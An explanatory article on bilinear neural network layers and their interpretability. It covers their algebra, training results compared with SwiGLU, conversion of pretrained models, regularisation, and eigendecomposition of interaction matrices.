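# Interpretability of bilinear models

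## Bilinear layers and why their weights can be read directly

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that multiplies two linear maps of the same input element by element, so each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Such layers interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because sums of products have simple algebra. Researchers can write the whole layer as a single array of numbers and use standard tools to split it into parts that add up to the layer's output on every possible input. The algebra does not guarantee that a person can understand those parts.

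A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a piece of text, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for all inputs. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately. The MLP layers contain about two thirds of a language model's parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023), the paper that proposed bilinear layers as an aid to understanding networks.

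### The ordinary layer, features and superposition

An ordinary MLP layer applies a linear map W, then a simple function to each resulting number on its own, then a second linear map P:

MLP(x) = P · ReLU(Wx)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number it outputs is the activation of one neuron. Without ReLU, the two maps would combine into the single matrix PW, whose entries give how strongly each input drives each output. With ReLU, such a matrix is valid only while the same neurons stay on. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the standard picture, in which the layer divides the input space into regions and applies a different affine map (a linear map plus a constant) in each. A layer with 40 inputs and 40 neurons can have 2⁴⁰ on–off patterns, about a trillion, which is too many to read the matrices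 one by one.

Single neurons are not good units of study either, because networks seem to represent properties of the input as directions in activation space, which may involve many neurons. Researchers call these directions features. One might represent "this text is in French", and another "the last word was a negation". A network can also represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to plot. When the inputs were dense, a model with two dimensions represented only the two most important of its five features, at right angles to each other. When each feature was rarely active, the model represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

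Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with each other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives the usual definition, that two feature directions interfere when their inner product is not zero. In a regular pentagon of vectors of length 1, a feature active at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU with a small negative offset sets all four false readings to zero, which is why *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the nonlinearity essential to storing features this way. The nonlinearity therefore helps ordinary layers store many features, though it also makes them hard to analyse. This kind of storage works best for rare features. If each of two independent features is active with probability p, the chance that exactly one is active grows in proportion to p, but the chance that both are active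 grows only as p². *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses this to explain why models tolerate so much overlap. For p = 1/1000, both features are active on only one input in a million.

Researchers usually recover features from superposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, smaller network trained on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, the latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each latent and rebuilds the activation vector as the sum of those directions, each weighted by its latent. Researchers who use SAEs assume, in the terms of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), that dense activations are sparse combinations of unknown feature vectors and that training will find those vectors. The reconstruction is imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025)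 cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

Some objections to SAEs would remain even if their reconstruction improved. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object that such methods describe which features are present, but not how the layer formed them or what they do downstream. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a forerunner of that paper, adds that an SAE reflects its training data, so its behaviour on other inputs is uncertain. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make a related objection, that activation-based methods imitate a network with functions of a different form from its own.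 This makes it hard to relate the resulting account to the network's parameters, or to edit those parameters with a predictable effect. The agreement is not quite independent, since Sharkey is an author of both this paper and *Bilinear MLPs*. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the ordinary network and train a second procedure to split its weight matrices into simple pieces, whereas Pearce and colleagues change the layer so that its weights can be split using algebra.

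### From gated units to the bilinear layer

The change is small, because most current language models already multiply the outputs of two linear maps. A gated linear unit (GLU) computes two linear maps of its input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results element by element. This multiplication is written ⊙, so (1, 2, 3) ⊙ (4, 5, 6) = (4, 10, 18). In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several nonlinear functions in transformers, as well as a variant with none. The inventors of the GLU had also suggested leaving the function out. They called the result a "bilinear" layer and credited the idea to Mnih and Hinton (2007).

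| Layer | Formula, without biases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | P · ReLU(Wx) |
| GLU | P (σ(Wx) ⊙ Vx), where σ is the sigmoid function |
| SwiGLU | P (Swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx), where Swish(z) = z·σ(z) |
| Bilinear | P (Wx ⊙ Vx) |

The gated layers have three weight matrices and the ordinary layer has two, so Shazeer cut the gated layers' hidden units by a third to keep the comparison fair. In Shazeer's language-modelling test, the bilinear layer did better than ReLU and slightly worse than SwiGLU. SwiGLU became the more widely used layer, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

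Despite its name, a bilinear layer is nonlinear in its input. A function of two arguments is bilinear when it is linear in each while the other is held fixed, as the product of Wx and Vy is. The layer uses the same vector x for both arguments, which makes it quadratic in x, so a stack of several layers does not collapse into one matrix.

### One output as a matrix, the whole layer as a tensor

Take a single hidden unit, number a. Call its row of W wₐ and its row of V vₐ. The unit computes

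gₐ(x) = (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x)

The dot product wₐ·x equals xᵀwₐ, a row times a column, and vₐ·x equals vₐᵀx. Substituting both and moving the brackets gives

gₐ(x) = (xᵀwₐ)(vₐᵀx) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x

The product wₐvₐᵀ, a column times a row, is a square matrix with one row and one column for each input. Its entry in row i and column j is wₐᵢvₐⱼ, the weight on xᵢxⱼ in the unit's output. Pearce and colleagues call it an interaction matrix because it describes how each pair of inputs interacts to produce the output.

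A case with two inputs shows all of this at work. Let w = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1). Then

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

and the interaction matrix wvᵀ has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). The diagonal holds the weights of the two squares. The other two entries, −1 and 6, both multiply x₁x₂ and add up to the 5.

Stacking the interaction matrices of all hidden units gives a three-way array with entries bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ. This is the bilinear tensor, and it contains everything the layer does before the output map P. Since P is linear, one can fold it in as well. Suppose somebody cares about one direction u in the layer's output, say the direction that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5. Hidden unit a feeds into that direction with some weight cₐ, which follows from P and u (cₐ = Σₖ uₖPₖₐ). The output along u is then

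xᵀQx, with Q = Σₐ cₐ wₐvₐᵀ

so a single matrix Q covers every route from the inputs through the layer to that output. No data went into computing it. In practice nobody needs to store the full tensor. In the smallest language model of Pearce and colleagues, with vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 hidden units per layer, the tensor of one layer would have 512³ entries, about 134 million, whereas W, V and P together have about 3 million. Analysts keep the three matrices and compute a Q of 512 by 512 when they want one.

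Part of each interaction matrix is redundant. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric matrix, ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric matrix, A = ½(M − Mᵀ), which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes nothing for any input x. In the example, replacing both −1 and 6 with their average, 2.5, leaves the polynomial unchanged. This replacement is useful because a symmetric matrix can always be decomposed into real eigenvalues and mutually orthogonal eigenvectors.

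Reading the weights of a bilinear layer should mean reading its symmetric tensor rather than the rows of W and V, because many different pairs of matrices produce the same layer. Swapping W and V, or doubling a row of one and halving the matching row of the other, leaves every output unchanged. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal. The tensor therefore depends only on what the layer computes, not on which W and V training happened to produce. Gated layers with a nonlinear function have no counterpart to this tensor. One can stack the three matrices of a SwiGLU layer into a three-way array, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that this array only stores the weights and does not act on the input as an operator.

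### Signs and biases

Multiplying the input of a bilinear layer by a number s multiplies both factors by s, and so multiplies the output by s². A discussion under the LessWrong post *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* notes a useful consequence, which is that each weight's share of the output does not depend on s. A drawback is that the vectors x and −x give the same output, because (−1)² = 1. If a network used one direction for the tone of a review, positive for praise and negative for blame, a bilinear layer that received only that direction would respond identically to both.

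The restriction applies only to flipping the sign of the whole input. When two features are present, flipping one changes the sign of their product, so a feature that is nearly always active can serve as a reference for the signs of other features. This may partly explain why Pearce and colleagues have not found the lack of linear terms a problem on real tasks, though they do not offer an explanation themselves.

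Biases, constants added to each linear map, remove the restriction. In an ordinary layer a bias only shifts the number that enters the nonlinearity. In a bilinear layer it multiplies the other factor as well:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c

Pearce and colleagues name the three groups of terms interaction, linear and constant. Adding the biases b = 1 and c = 2 to the example above adds 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 to its polynomial. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which both produced 3 without biases, now produce 10 and 0. A unit with w = 0 and b = 1 reduces to v·x + c, so a bilinear layer with biases can contain a purely linear unit.

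To include biases in the same analysis, we can put a constant 1 in front of the input, so that x becomes (1, x), and attach the biases to W and V as an extra column. The layer then needs no separate bias terms, and each interaction matrix has one more row and column. The corner entry holds the constant term, the rest of the new row and column hold the linear terms, and the remaining block holds the interactions between pairs of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this longer input throughout.

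In principle, a bilinear layer with biases is very flexible. For inputs that are 0 or 1, it can compute AND as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. However, Pearce and colleagues report that trained models often fail to use the biases and instead learn quadratic regularities in the data. They left biases out of most of their models, which did not hurt performance, but kept them for a toy classification task where the network had to learn a threshold.

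### Sharkey's argument about how features arise

That a layer equals a tensor does not yet show that the tensor helps anyone understand features. Sharkey's 2023 note has an argument for this, and it begins by putting ordinary and bilinear layers into the same form. Any layer that applies a function σ to each entry of Wx can be rewritten as

σ(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx, with m(x)ᵢ = σ(Wx)ᵢ / (Wx)ᵢ

as long as the entry of Wx is not zero. He calls m(x) the modifier vector. The linear map Wx supplies a default output, and the modifier adjusts it entry by entry. For ReLU the modifier consists of ones and zeros: if Wx = (2, −3), the output is (2, 0) and the modifier is (1, 0). To explain why a layer produced one output feature and not another, one would have to explain the modifier. But the formula for the modifier has the layer's own output in the numerator, so one has to run the layer to get it, and Sharkey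 objects that this is circular. In a bilinear layer the modifier of Vx is simply Wx, a linear function of the input.

"Circular" is a little strong for ReLU, because a neuron's modifier is 1 exactly when w·x is positive, which is easy to check. The modifier is harder to analyze when the input is a mixture of features. Suppose feature d₁ contributes 2 to w·x and feature d₂ contributes −1. The modifier is 1 for d₁ alone, 0 for d₂ alone, and 1 for both together, but it is 0 for both if d₂ is three times as strong. Each feature's effect on the modifier depends on the rest of the input, so you can't add up the features' separate effects. You can with a linear modifier, and Sharkey's argument depends on this additivity.

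He works it out for an input that is a sum of features, x = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature dᵢ. Multiplying out the brackets gives

Wx ⊙ Vx = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (Wdᵢ ⊙ Vdⱼ)

The vector Wdᵢ ⊙ Vdⱼ depends only on the weights and the two features, so one can compute it once and reuse it across inputs. Sharkey calls such a layer "additively pairwise nonlinear". It falls between a linear layer, where features do not interact, and a ReLU layer, where each feature's effect may depend on all the others.

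How much work this saves depends on the number of features. The SAEs of Pearce and colleagues allow 30 active latents at a time, which makes 465 pairs per output on each input, counting each feature's pair with itself. Their small dictionaries have 2,048 latents, which makes about 2.1 million possible pairs per output. Each pair is simple, but the full list is readable only if most of its entries are close to zero. The formula also assumes that the features sum exactly to x, but an SAE leaves an error, which interacts with the features and with itself.

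Sharkey hopes that a modest set of default features and a modest set of modifiers might explain how a layer builds a vast number of features. Networks might represent a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, a hypothesis that he notes nobody had confirmed. If so, no one could list them all. He borrows Chris Olah's analogy to a computer program, which may accept exponentially many inputs but which we can still understand by understanding its code.

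Sharkey rightly marks this part of the note as more speculative than the rest. It assumes that people can understand large linear maps. If they can't, he writes, mechanistic interpretability is doomed even for large linear regressions. The approach also requires choosing default features and modifiers, and the algebra doesn't settle that choice because a linear map has no preferred set of directions. Sharkey considers singular vectors, then suggests that directions that are as statistically independent as possible over the data might be better. Finding those directions would require data, though, and the method is appealing because it doesn't need any. He says that whether the approach works is "ultimately an empirical question", and the note contains no experiments.

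## Choosing and training a bilinear network

Sharkey left the usefulness of bilinear layers to be tested by experiment, which requires trained networks that contain them. Researchers can either train such a network from scratch or take a network with gated layers and remove the nonlinear function from the gates. Either way, the bilinear network may predict slightly worse than the one it replaces. The size of that loss could affect whether bilinear layers are used outside research.

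### Training from scratch

Shazeer trained transformers with a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder to fill in missing stretches of web text. All versions used the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. The score was the loss on unseen text, which is lower when the model gives the correct words a higher probability. Pearce and colleagues later ran a smaller comparison of gated layers. In the table, ReGLU is a gated layer with ReLU in the gate. The losses are comparable only within one study.

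| Comparison | ReLU | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, full training run | 1.677 | 1.648 | 1.645 | 1.636 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal passes over the data | – | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal training time | – | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

In Shazeer's test, replacing ReLU with SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.041, and replacing it with a bilinear layer lowered the loss by 0.029, about 70% as much. Most of the benefit of gating therefore came from multiplying two linear maps, and the rest came from the function applied to one of them. The original GLU, which uses a sigmoid for that function, had a loss of 1.663, which is worse than the bilinear layer's loss with no function there.

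Each full-length figure comes from a single run. Shazeer also did four shorter runs of each kind to measure the variation between runs, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.003 to 0.010. In those runs the bilinear layer averaged 1.960, between ReLU at 1.997 and SwiGLU at 1.944, so that order is probably real. The gap of 0.003 between bilinear and ReGLU in the full runs could easily be due to chance.

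Results on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning were noisier. Average scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of such tasks, were 72.76 for ReLU, 73.81 for bilinear and 74.56 for SwiGLU. On the older GLUE collection, bilinear and ReLU were practically tied. The bilinear model had the best exact-match score of the eight variants on SQuAD, a question-answering test, but with only one fine-tuning run per model, I think this is weak evidence of a real advantage.

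Shazeer did not explain why gated layers work so well. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, suggests that broken symmetry may partly explain it, but the note has no experiments. A bilinear layer computes the same function if W and V are swapped, or if a row of W is multiplied by a positive number and the matching row of V is divided by it. Applying Swish to one factor of the layer breaks both symmetries. Applying ReLU instead breaks only the first, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). If the asymmetry does help, its role is modest, since the fully symmetric layer already has most of the gain in Shazeer's results.

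The third weight matrix of a gated or bilinear layer also adds parameters. In a typical transformer layer with vectors of d numbers, attention has about 4d² parameters and an ordinary MLP with 4d hidden units has 8d². A bilinear MLP of the same width has 12d², so the transformer layer's total rises by 33%, from 12d² to 16d². *Weight-based Decomposition* recommends 3d hidden units instead, which limits the increase to 8%. Cutting the hidden units by a third, as Shazeer does, removes the increase.

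Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The three kinds of layer they compared all have three matrices, so each kind could have the same width. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes over the data. The difference almost disappeared when all the models trained for the same amount of time.

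Those two results together imply that a pass over the data took roughly 6% longer with SwiGLU. This difference depends on the software as much as on the layer, and Pearce and colleagues warn that a more efficient implementation could change it. The data penalty is the safer figure to plan with. It matters less when training is limited by computing time rather than by text, which is why Pearce and colleagues see little disadvantage in bilinear layers when data is abundant.

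They otherwise used a standard training recipe, with the AdamW optimiser and GPT-2's method of choosing random initial weights. They trained bilinear models of up to 335 million parameters on about 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

### Bilinear attention

All of these models kept ordinary attention, which is not a polynomial. Each position i in the text has a query vector qᵢ, and each position j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, all computed by linear maps from the vectors at those positions. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how much position i should draw on position j. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output at i is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights.

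Bilinear attention, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define it, drops the softmax and multiplies two separate sets of scores:

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Suppose the first set of scores for three positions is (2, 0, −1) and the second is (1, 3, −2). Softmax on the first set gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Bilinear attention multiplies the two scores for each position, which gives weights of 2, 0 and 2. The third position gets a large weight because both of its scores are negative, and a position whose scores had opposite signs would get a negative weight. The weights need not sum to 1. Each output is a polynomial of degree 5 in the inputs, which matters when tracing a computation through several layers.

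In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (2026), interpretability researcher Logan Riggs tested how much this change hurts performance. Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, with every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs and softmax or bilinear attention, and compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Switching to bilinear MLPs made almost no difference. Switching to bilinear attention slightly increased the data needed, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches.

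Several things make the 4% uncertain. The second set of queries and keys gave the models with bilinear attention 10% more parameters. Softmax attention also ran much faster because it had specialised GPU code, but Riggs ignored this by treating all models as equally fast per step. In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs suspects the cause was the training code, which other people had tuned for softmax attention at that size, though the result could also mean that bilinear variants improve with scale.

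Riggs also normalised the queries and keys. This step is not polynomial, so the algebra does not cover a small part of even the "fully bilinear" model. Overall, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax, and this range is a better guide than the 4%.

Bilinear attention might become cheaper than softmax on very long texts. Multiplying two dot products is the same as taking one dot product of longer vectors, which list all pairwise products of entries:

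(qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ) = (qᵢ ⊗ q′ᵢ)·(kⱼ ⊗ k′ⱼ)

The query part no longer depends on j, so one can sum the keys and values over positions first and then multiply by the query. For a text of n positions and queries of h numbers, the work grows as n·h³, whereas comparing every position with every other takes n²·h. The rearrangement therefore takes less work once n exceeds h², which is about 16,000 positions for h = 128 (the post's figure of "1,600" is a slip).

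This form of attention is less flexible than softmax attention, because its n-by-n table of attention weights has rank at most h², whereas softmax can produce a table of full rank. But a table with fewer than h² rows can't exceed that rank anyway, so the limit only applies at the lengths where the shortcut saves work.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. They cite four works, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. Sharkey's note has no experiments and Pearce and colleagues kept softmax attention, so much of the evidence for transformers that are bilinear throughout comes from Riggs's runs.

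### Converting a trained model

Training from scratch is expensive for large models, and Pearce and colleagues found a way around it for models with SwiGLU. The Swish function has an adjustable number β:

Swish_β(z) = z·σ(βz)

The sigmoid σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. SwiGLU normally uses β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is ½ for every z, so Swish becomes z/2, which is linear, and the weights can absorb the factor of ½. Lowering β from 1 to 0 therefore turns a SwiGLU layer into a bilinear one without adding or removing any weights. For z = −2, Swish gives −0.24 at β = 1, −0.54 at β = 0.5 and −1 at β = 0. The gate suppresses negative values less as β falls, so the other weights have to adapt.

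Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of FineWeb and then trained for another 280 million, all on a single GPU. The total of 400 million tokens is about 0.013% of the original training data. As a baseline, they trained the unconverted model on the same text, because TinyLlama had learned from a different mixture and would improve on FineWeb in any case. The converted model ended with a loss about 0.05 higher than the baseline, and the gap was still shrinking. At that gap, the probability it gives the correct next token is about 5% lower in the geometric mean.

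An earlier attempt in *Weight-based Decomposition* shows why the baseline matters. The converted TinyLlama had a lower validation loss on FineWeb than the original model, but a higher one than an unconverted model that was also trained further. The original model's loss was 2.559. Training on 105 million tokens brought it to 2.450 with conversion and 2.294 without, and the converted model was still at 2.354 after 500 million tokens. In the same experiments, setting β to zero at once worked as well as lowering it gradually, which suggests that the schedule is not critical.

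*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, nevertheless states that getting a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch. Its example is LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 SwiGLU layers to replace. This claim is too general, since the TinyLlama experiments got bilinear layers from a pretrained model with little compute. Training from scratch may still be necessary in practice to get a bilinear model as good as the original. The experiments report only loss, on one model, so they don't show whether a converted model keeps its factual knowledge or its ability to follow instructions.

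*Weight-based Decomposition* warns that conversion may also alter the model's knowledge and internal circuits in unpredictable ways, and recommends using the bilinear model as well as studying it. If people kept using the original model, an explanation of the bilinear one might not apply to it.

### Regularisation and readable weights

Networks that predict equally well can differ in how readable their weights are. Regularisation, meaning any measure that discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data, can make a large difference to readability. Pearce and colleagues tested several kinds of regularisation on small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They looked at the eigenvector components of each digit's score, which are terms of the form λ(v·x)² that add up to the score. Here x is the image, v is a pattern of pixels, and the eigenvalue λ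 sets how much that pattern counts.

Without regularisation, the strongest components put weight on isolated pixels, often near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Adding random noise to every pixel during training removed most of this overfitting and gave patterns that look more like strokes and digits. Independent Gaussian noise on each pixel gave the best balance of accuracy and readability. Turning random pixels black or white did worse on both, and smooth patches of noise did not reduce the overfitting.

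A short calculation suggests why Gaussian noise helps, though Pearce and colleagues do not give one. Let a = v·x be a component's reading on a clean image, and suppose noise adds a random amount with variance s² to it, where v has length 1. The variance of the component's output is then

λ²(4a²s² + 2s⁴)

For a pattern on edge pixels, a is zero on nearly every image, so the component contributes almost no information but still adds noise of variance 2λ²s⁴ to the score. Training can reduce that noise by shrinking λ.

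Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, instead pushed the many small eigenvalues towards zero, so analysts had fewer components to examine. It left the patterns themselves mostly unchanged, though *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that it also removed fine-grained speckle from them and reduced accuracy somewhat.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no visible difference, even at rates above 50%. Adding noise to the activations inside the network didn't either, although Pearce and colleagues caution that their models may be too shallow to show an effect. In the earlier paper, adding noise to the input of every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34% and made the edge pixels fade. Since that method also adds noise to the image, the image noise may explain most of the improvement.

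Other changes to the training images made the patterns smoother but did not prevent overfitting. Shifting digits by up to 7 pixels produced several copies of the same pattern at different positions, which raised the rank (the number of components that matter). Rotation broadened the patterns, and blur softened them a little. With all three changes, the models still learned accidental patches near the edges unless training also included noise.

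On one point Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves. Their main text says that more input noise gives a lower rank and refers to an appendix for evidence, but the appendix says that input noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and that weight decay decreases it. The appendix measures the effective number of components as

(Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ²

Four equal eigenvalues give 4, a single nonzero eigenvalue gives 1, and eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 2. The appendix is more reliable than the main text because it reports the measurement that the main text is based on.

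The variance formula supports the same conclusion. On a blank image, the noise in the score has variance 2s⁴Σλᵢ². One component with an eigenvalue of 1 gives 2s⁴, while four with eigenvalues of ¼ give only s⁴/2. Training with noise therefore favours many moderate components over a few large ones. Anyone who wants a short list of clean patterns has reason to use both input noise and weight decay, as Pearce and colleagues did for their main image models.

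All of these tests used small image classifiers. Pearce and colleagues trained their language models with mild weight decay and did not run a similar comparison on them. Random noise also has no obvious equivalent for text, which is a sequence of discrete tokens.

### The objection from deployed models

The language models people use have SwiGLU or similar layers, so explaining a bilinear network does not explain those models. This objection applies even if the bilinear network takes little compute to train and has readable weights.

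Riggs answered this in 2026 by pointing out that bilinear and SwiGLU layers differ only in the Swish function. They share properties that ordinary MLPs lack. A ReLU layer has a fixed limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in the input. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers have no such limit because they multiply two maps of the input, and the slope of a product can keep growing, as the slope of x² does with x. Both can also use one hidden unit for two opposite meanings, since the product can be positive or negative. On this view, findings about bilinear layers may transfer to SwiGLU better than findings about the ReLU layers that much interpretability research has studied.

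The argument is reasonable, but networks with similar formulas can learn different solutions. Swish never falls below about −0.28 and approaches zero for strongly negative inputs, so a strongly negative gate nearly switches a SwiGLU unit off, whereas a bilinear unit multiplies by the full negative value. Riggs notes that bilinear attention spreads its weights over more positions than softmax attention does, and expects larger differences in attention than in the MLPs.

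Riggs's other answer is that smaller models are worth building too. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs doubts that developers would adopt bilinear models at the frontier if they scaled much worse, say by 50%. But smaller models for single tasks could still be valuable where failures have serious consequences, as in self-driving cars, if people could understand them well enough to make them reliable. The argument depends heavily on that understanding, and Riggs admits to being unable so far to interpret even a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small.

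No one knows how well bilinear models would perform at the size of current products. The largest one in these from-scratch comparisons has about 500 million parameters and the converted TinyLlama has 1.1 billion, while *Tensor Methods for Language Models* puts production models at tens to hundreds of billions. The small penalties found so far don't establish a trend, because the studies used different data, code and measures. A proper test would train both kinds of model at several sizes, tune the settings separately for each, and compare them on tasks as well as loss. Riggs would like a few people to do this but considers the interpretability work itself a higher priority, and guesses that four or five people work in the field full time.

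## Breaking one output into its parts

The interaction matrix for one output of a 512-dimensional layer has 131,328 distinct entries, far too many to read. The matrix's eigenvectors give a shorter description of the output as a sum of at most 512 squares. This sum is exact for every input, and in the networks studied so far, often only a few of the squares are large. But squares are not always a good way to describe what a layer computes, as an example with two inputs shows.

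### The procedure for one layer

1. Choose an output direction u, such as the direction that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5.
2. Add up the interaction matrices of the hidden units, each weighted by how strongly its unit feeds into u. The sum is Q.
3. Replace Q with ½(Q + Qᵀ), which leaves the output unchanged.
4. Compute the eigenvalues λᵢ and the eigenvectors vᵢ.
5. Sort them by |λᵢ|, keep the first k and drop the rest.
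6. Measure how much worse the truncated layer does.

Step 4 always works because step 3 has made Q symmetric. With eigenvectors of length 1, the output along u becomes

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each component depends on the input only through vᵢ·x. A component with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. Because vᵢ·x is squared, the sign of vᵢ is arbitrary. In an image model, a picture that matches only the positive pixels of vᵢ or only the negative ones gives a large activation, but a picture that matches both gives a small one. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. One component can therefore represent two patterns. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, for example, the positive and negative pixels of one eigenvector for the digit 1 show 1s with different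 slants.

Keeping the k terms with the largest |λᵢ| gives the best rank-k approximation of Q, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors over its entries. It also limits the error on any input, including untested ones. If the eigenvalues are 5, −3, 0.5 and 0.1 and the analyst keeps the first two, the dropped part lies between 0 and 0.5|x|². Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds of this kind could eventually support safety guarantees.

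The bound treats all input directions alike, but real inputs are larger along some directions than others. A component's average contribution is λᵢ times the average of (vᵢ·x)², so a component with a large eigenvalue contributes nothing if its eigenvector covers only pixels that are always blank. For some of its pictures, *Weight-based Decomposition* therefore ranks eigenvectors by their mean activation over the data, which favours patterns that look like complete digits. Step 6 needs data for the same reason. The analyst can compute the components from the weights alone, but has to test on real inputs to find out whether the dropped ones mattered.

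### A product split into squares

Suppose the output is x₁x₂. Dividing its coefficient equally between the two off-diagonal positions gives Q the rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

At x = (3, 1), the components give 4 and −1, which add up to 3. The split is exact, but "x₁ times x₂" is a simpler description of the same function, because the eigenvectors replace one multiplication with two squares of mixtures of the inputs, which partly cancel. At x = (10, 0), the components give 25 and −25. The output is zero because the second input is zero, which is obvious from the product but hard to see from two large opposing components.

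Truncation also goes wrong here. The two eigenvalues have the same magnitude, so sorting by |λ| doesn't rank one above the other. Either component alone is a poor substitute for the product, because the first is never negative and the second is never positive.

Nearly every hidden unit has this problem. A unit computes the single product (w·x)(v·x), but its symmetrised matrix has the eigenvalues

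½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|)

Unless w and v are parallel, a unit has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. For w = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1), they are 4.04 and −3.04. Eigenvalues of both signs also occur in trained models. In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that resembles an AND between negation words and sentiment, and its two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. Keeping only the one with the larger magnitude, −0.66, would leave an output that is never positive.

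An analyst who sees one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue can undo the split. Write p = √λ₁(v₁·x) and n = √|λ₂|(v₂·x). The two components then add up to

p² − n² = (p + n)(p − n)

which is again a product of two linear readings. In the example, p + n is x₁ and p − n is x₂. The trick works when two components carry nearly all of the output. With two positive and two negative eigenvalues, the analyst has to decide which to pair, and nothing in Q settles it.

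### Choosing a method by what is already known

Someone who already knew that x₁ and x₂ were the meaningful features would not need eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues choose the method based on which features are available.

| Features already known | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Rewrite the tensor in terms of the features | A weight for every pair of input features, for each output feature |
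| Outputs only | Eigendecomposition of Q | A ranked list of squares for each output |
| Neither | Higher-order singular value decomposition | A ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

Rewriting the tensor takes only matrix multiplication. If d and d′ are the directions of two input features, their interaction has the weight dᵀQd′. When the features come from SAEs, the input directions are decoder directions of the SAE on the layer's input, and the output directions are encoder directions of the SAE on the layer's output. Applying ReLU to the weighted sum of all pairs of input latents then gives the activation of the output latent. In the worked example, this method returns a single interaction, between x₁ and x₂. Its weakness is that the features must be found first, usually from data, so the analysis is no longer based on weights alone.

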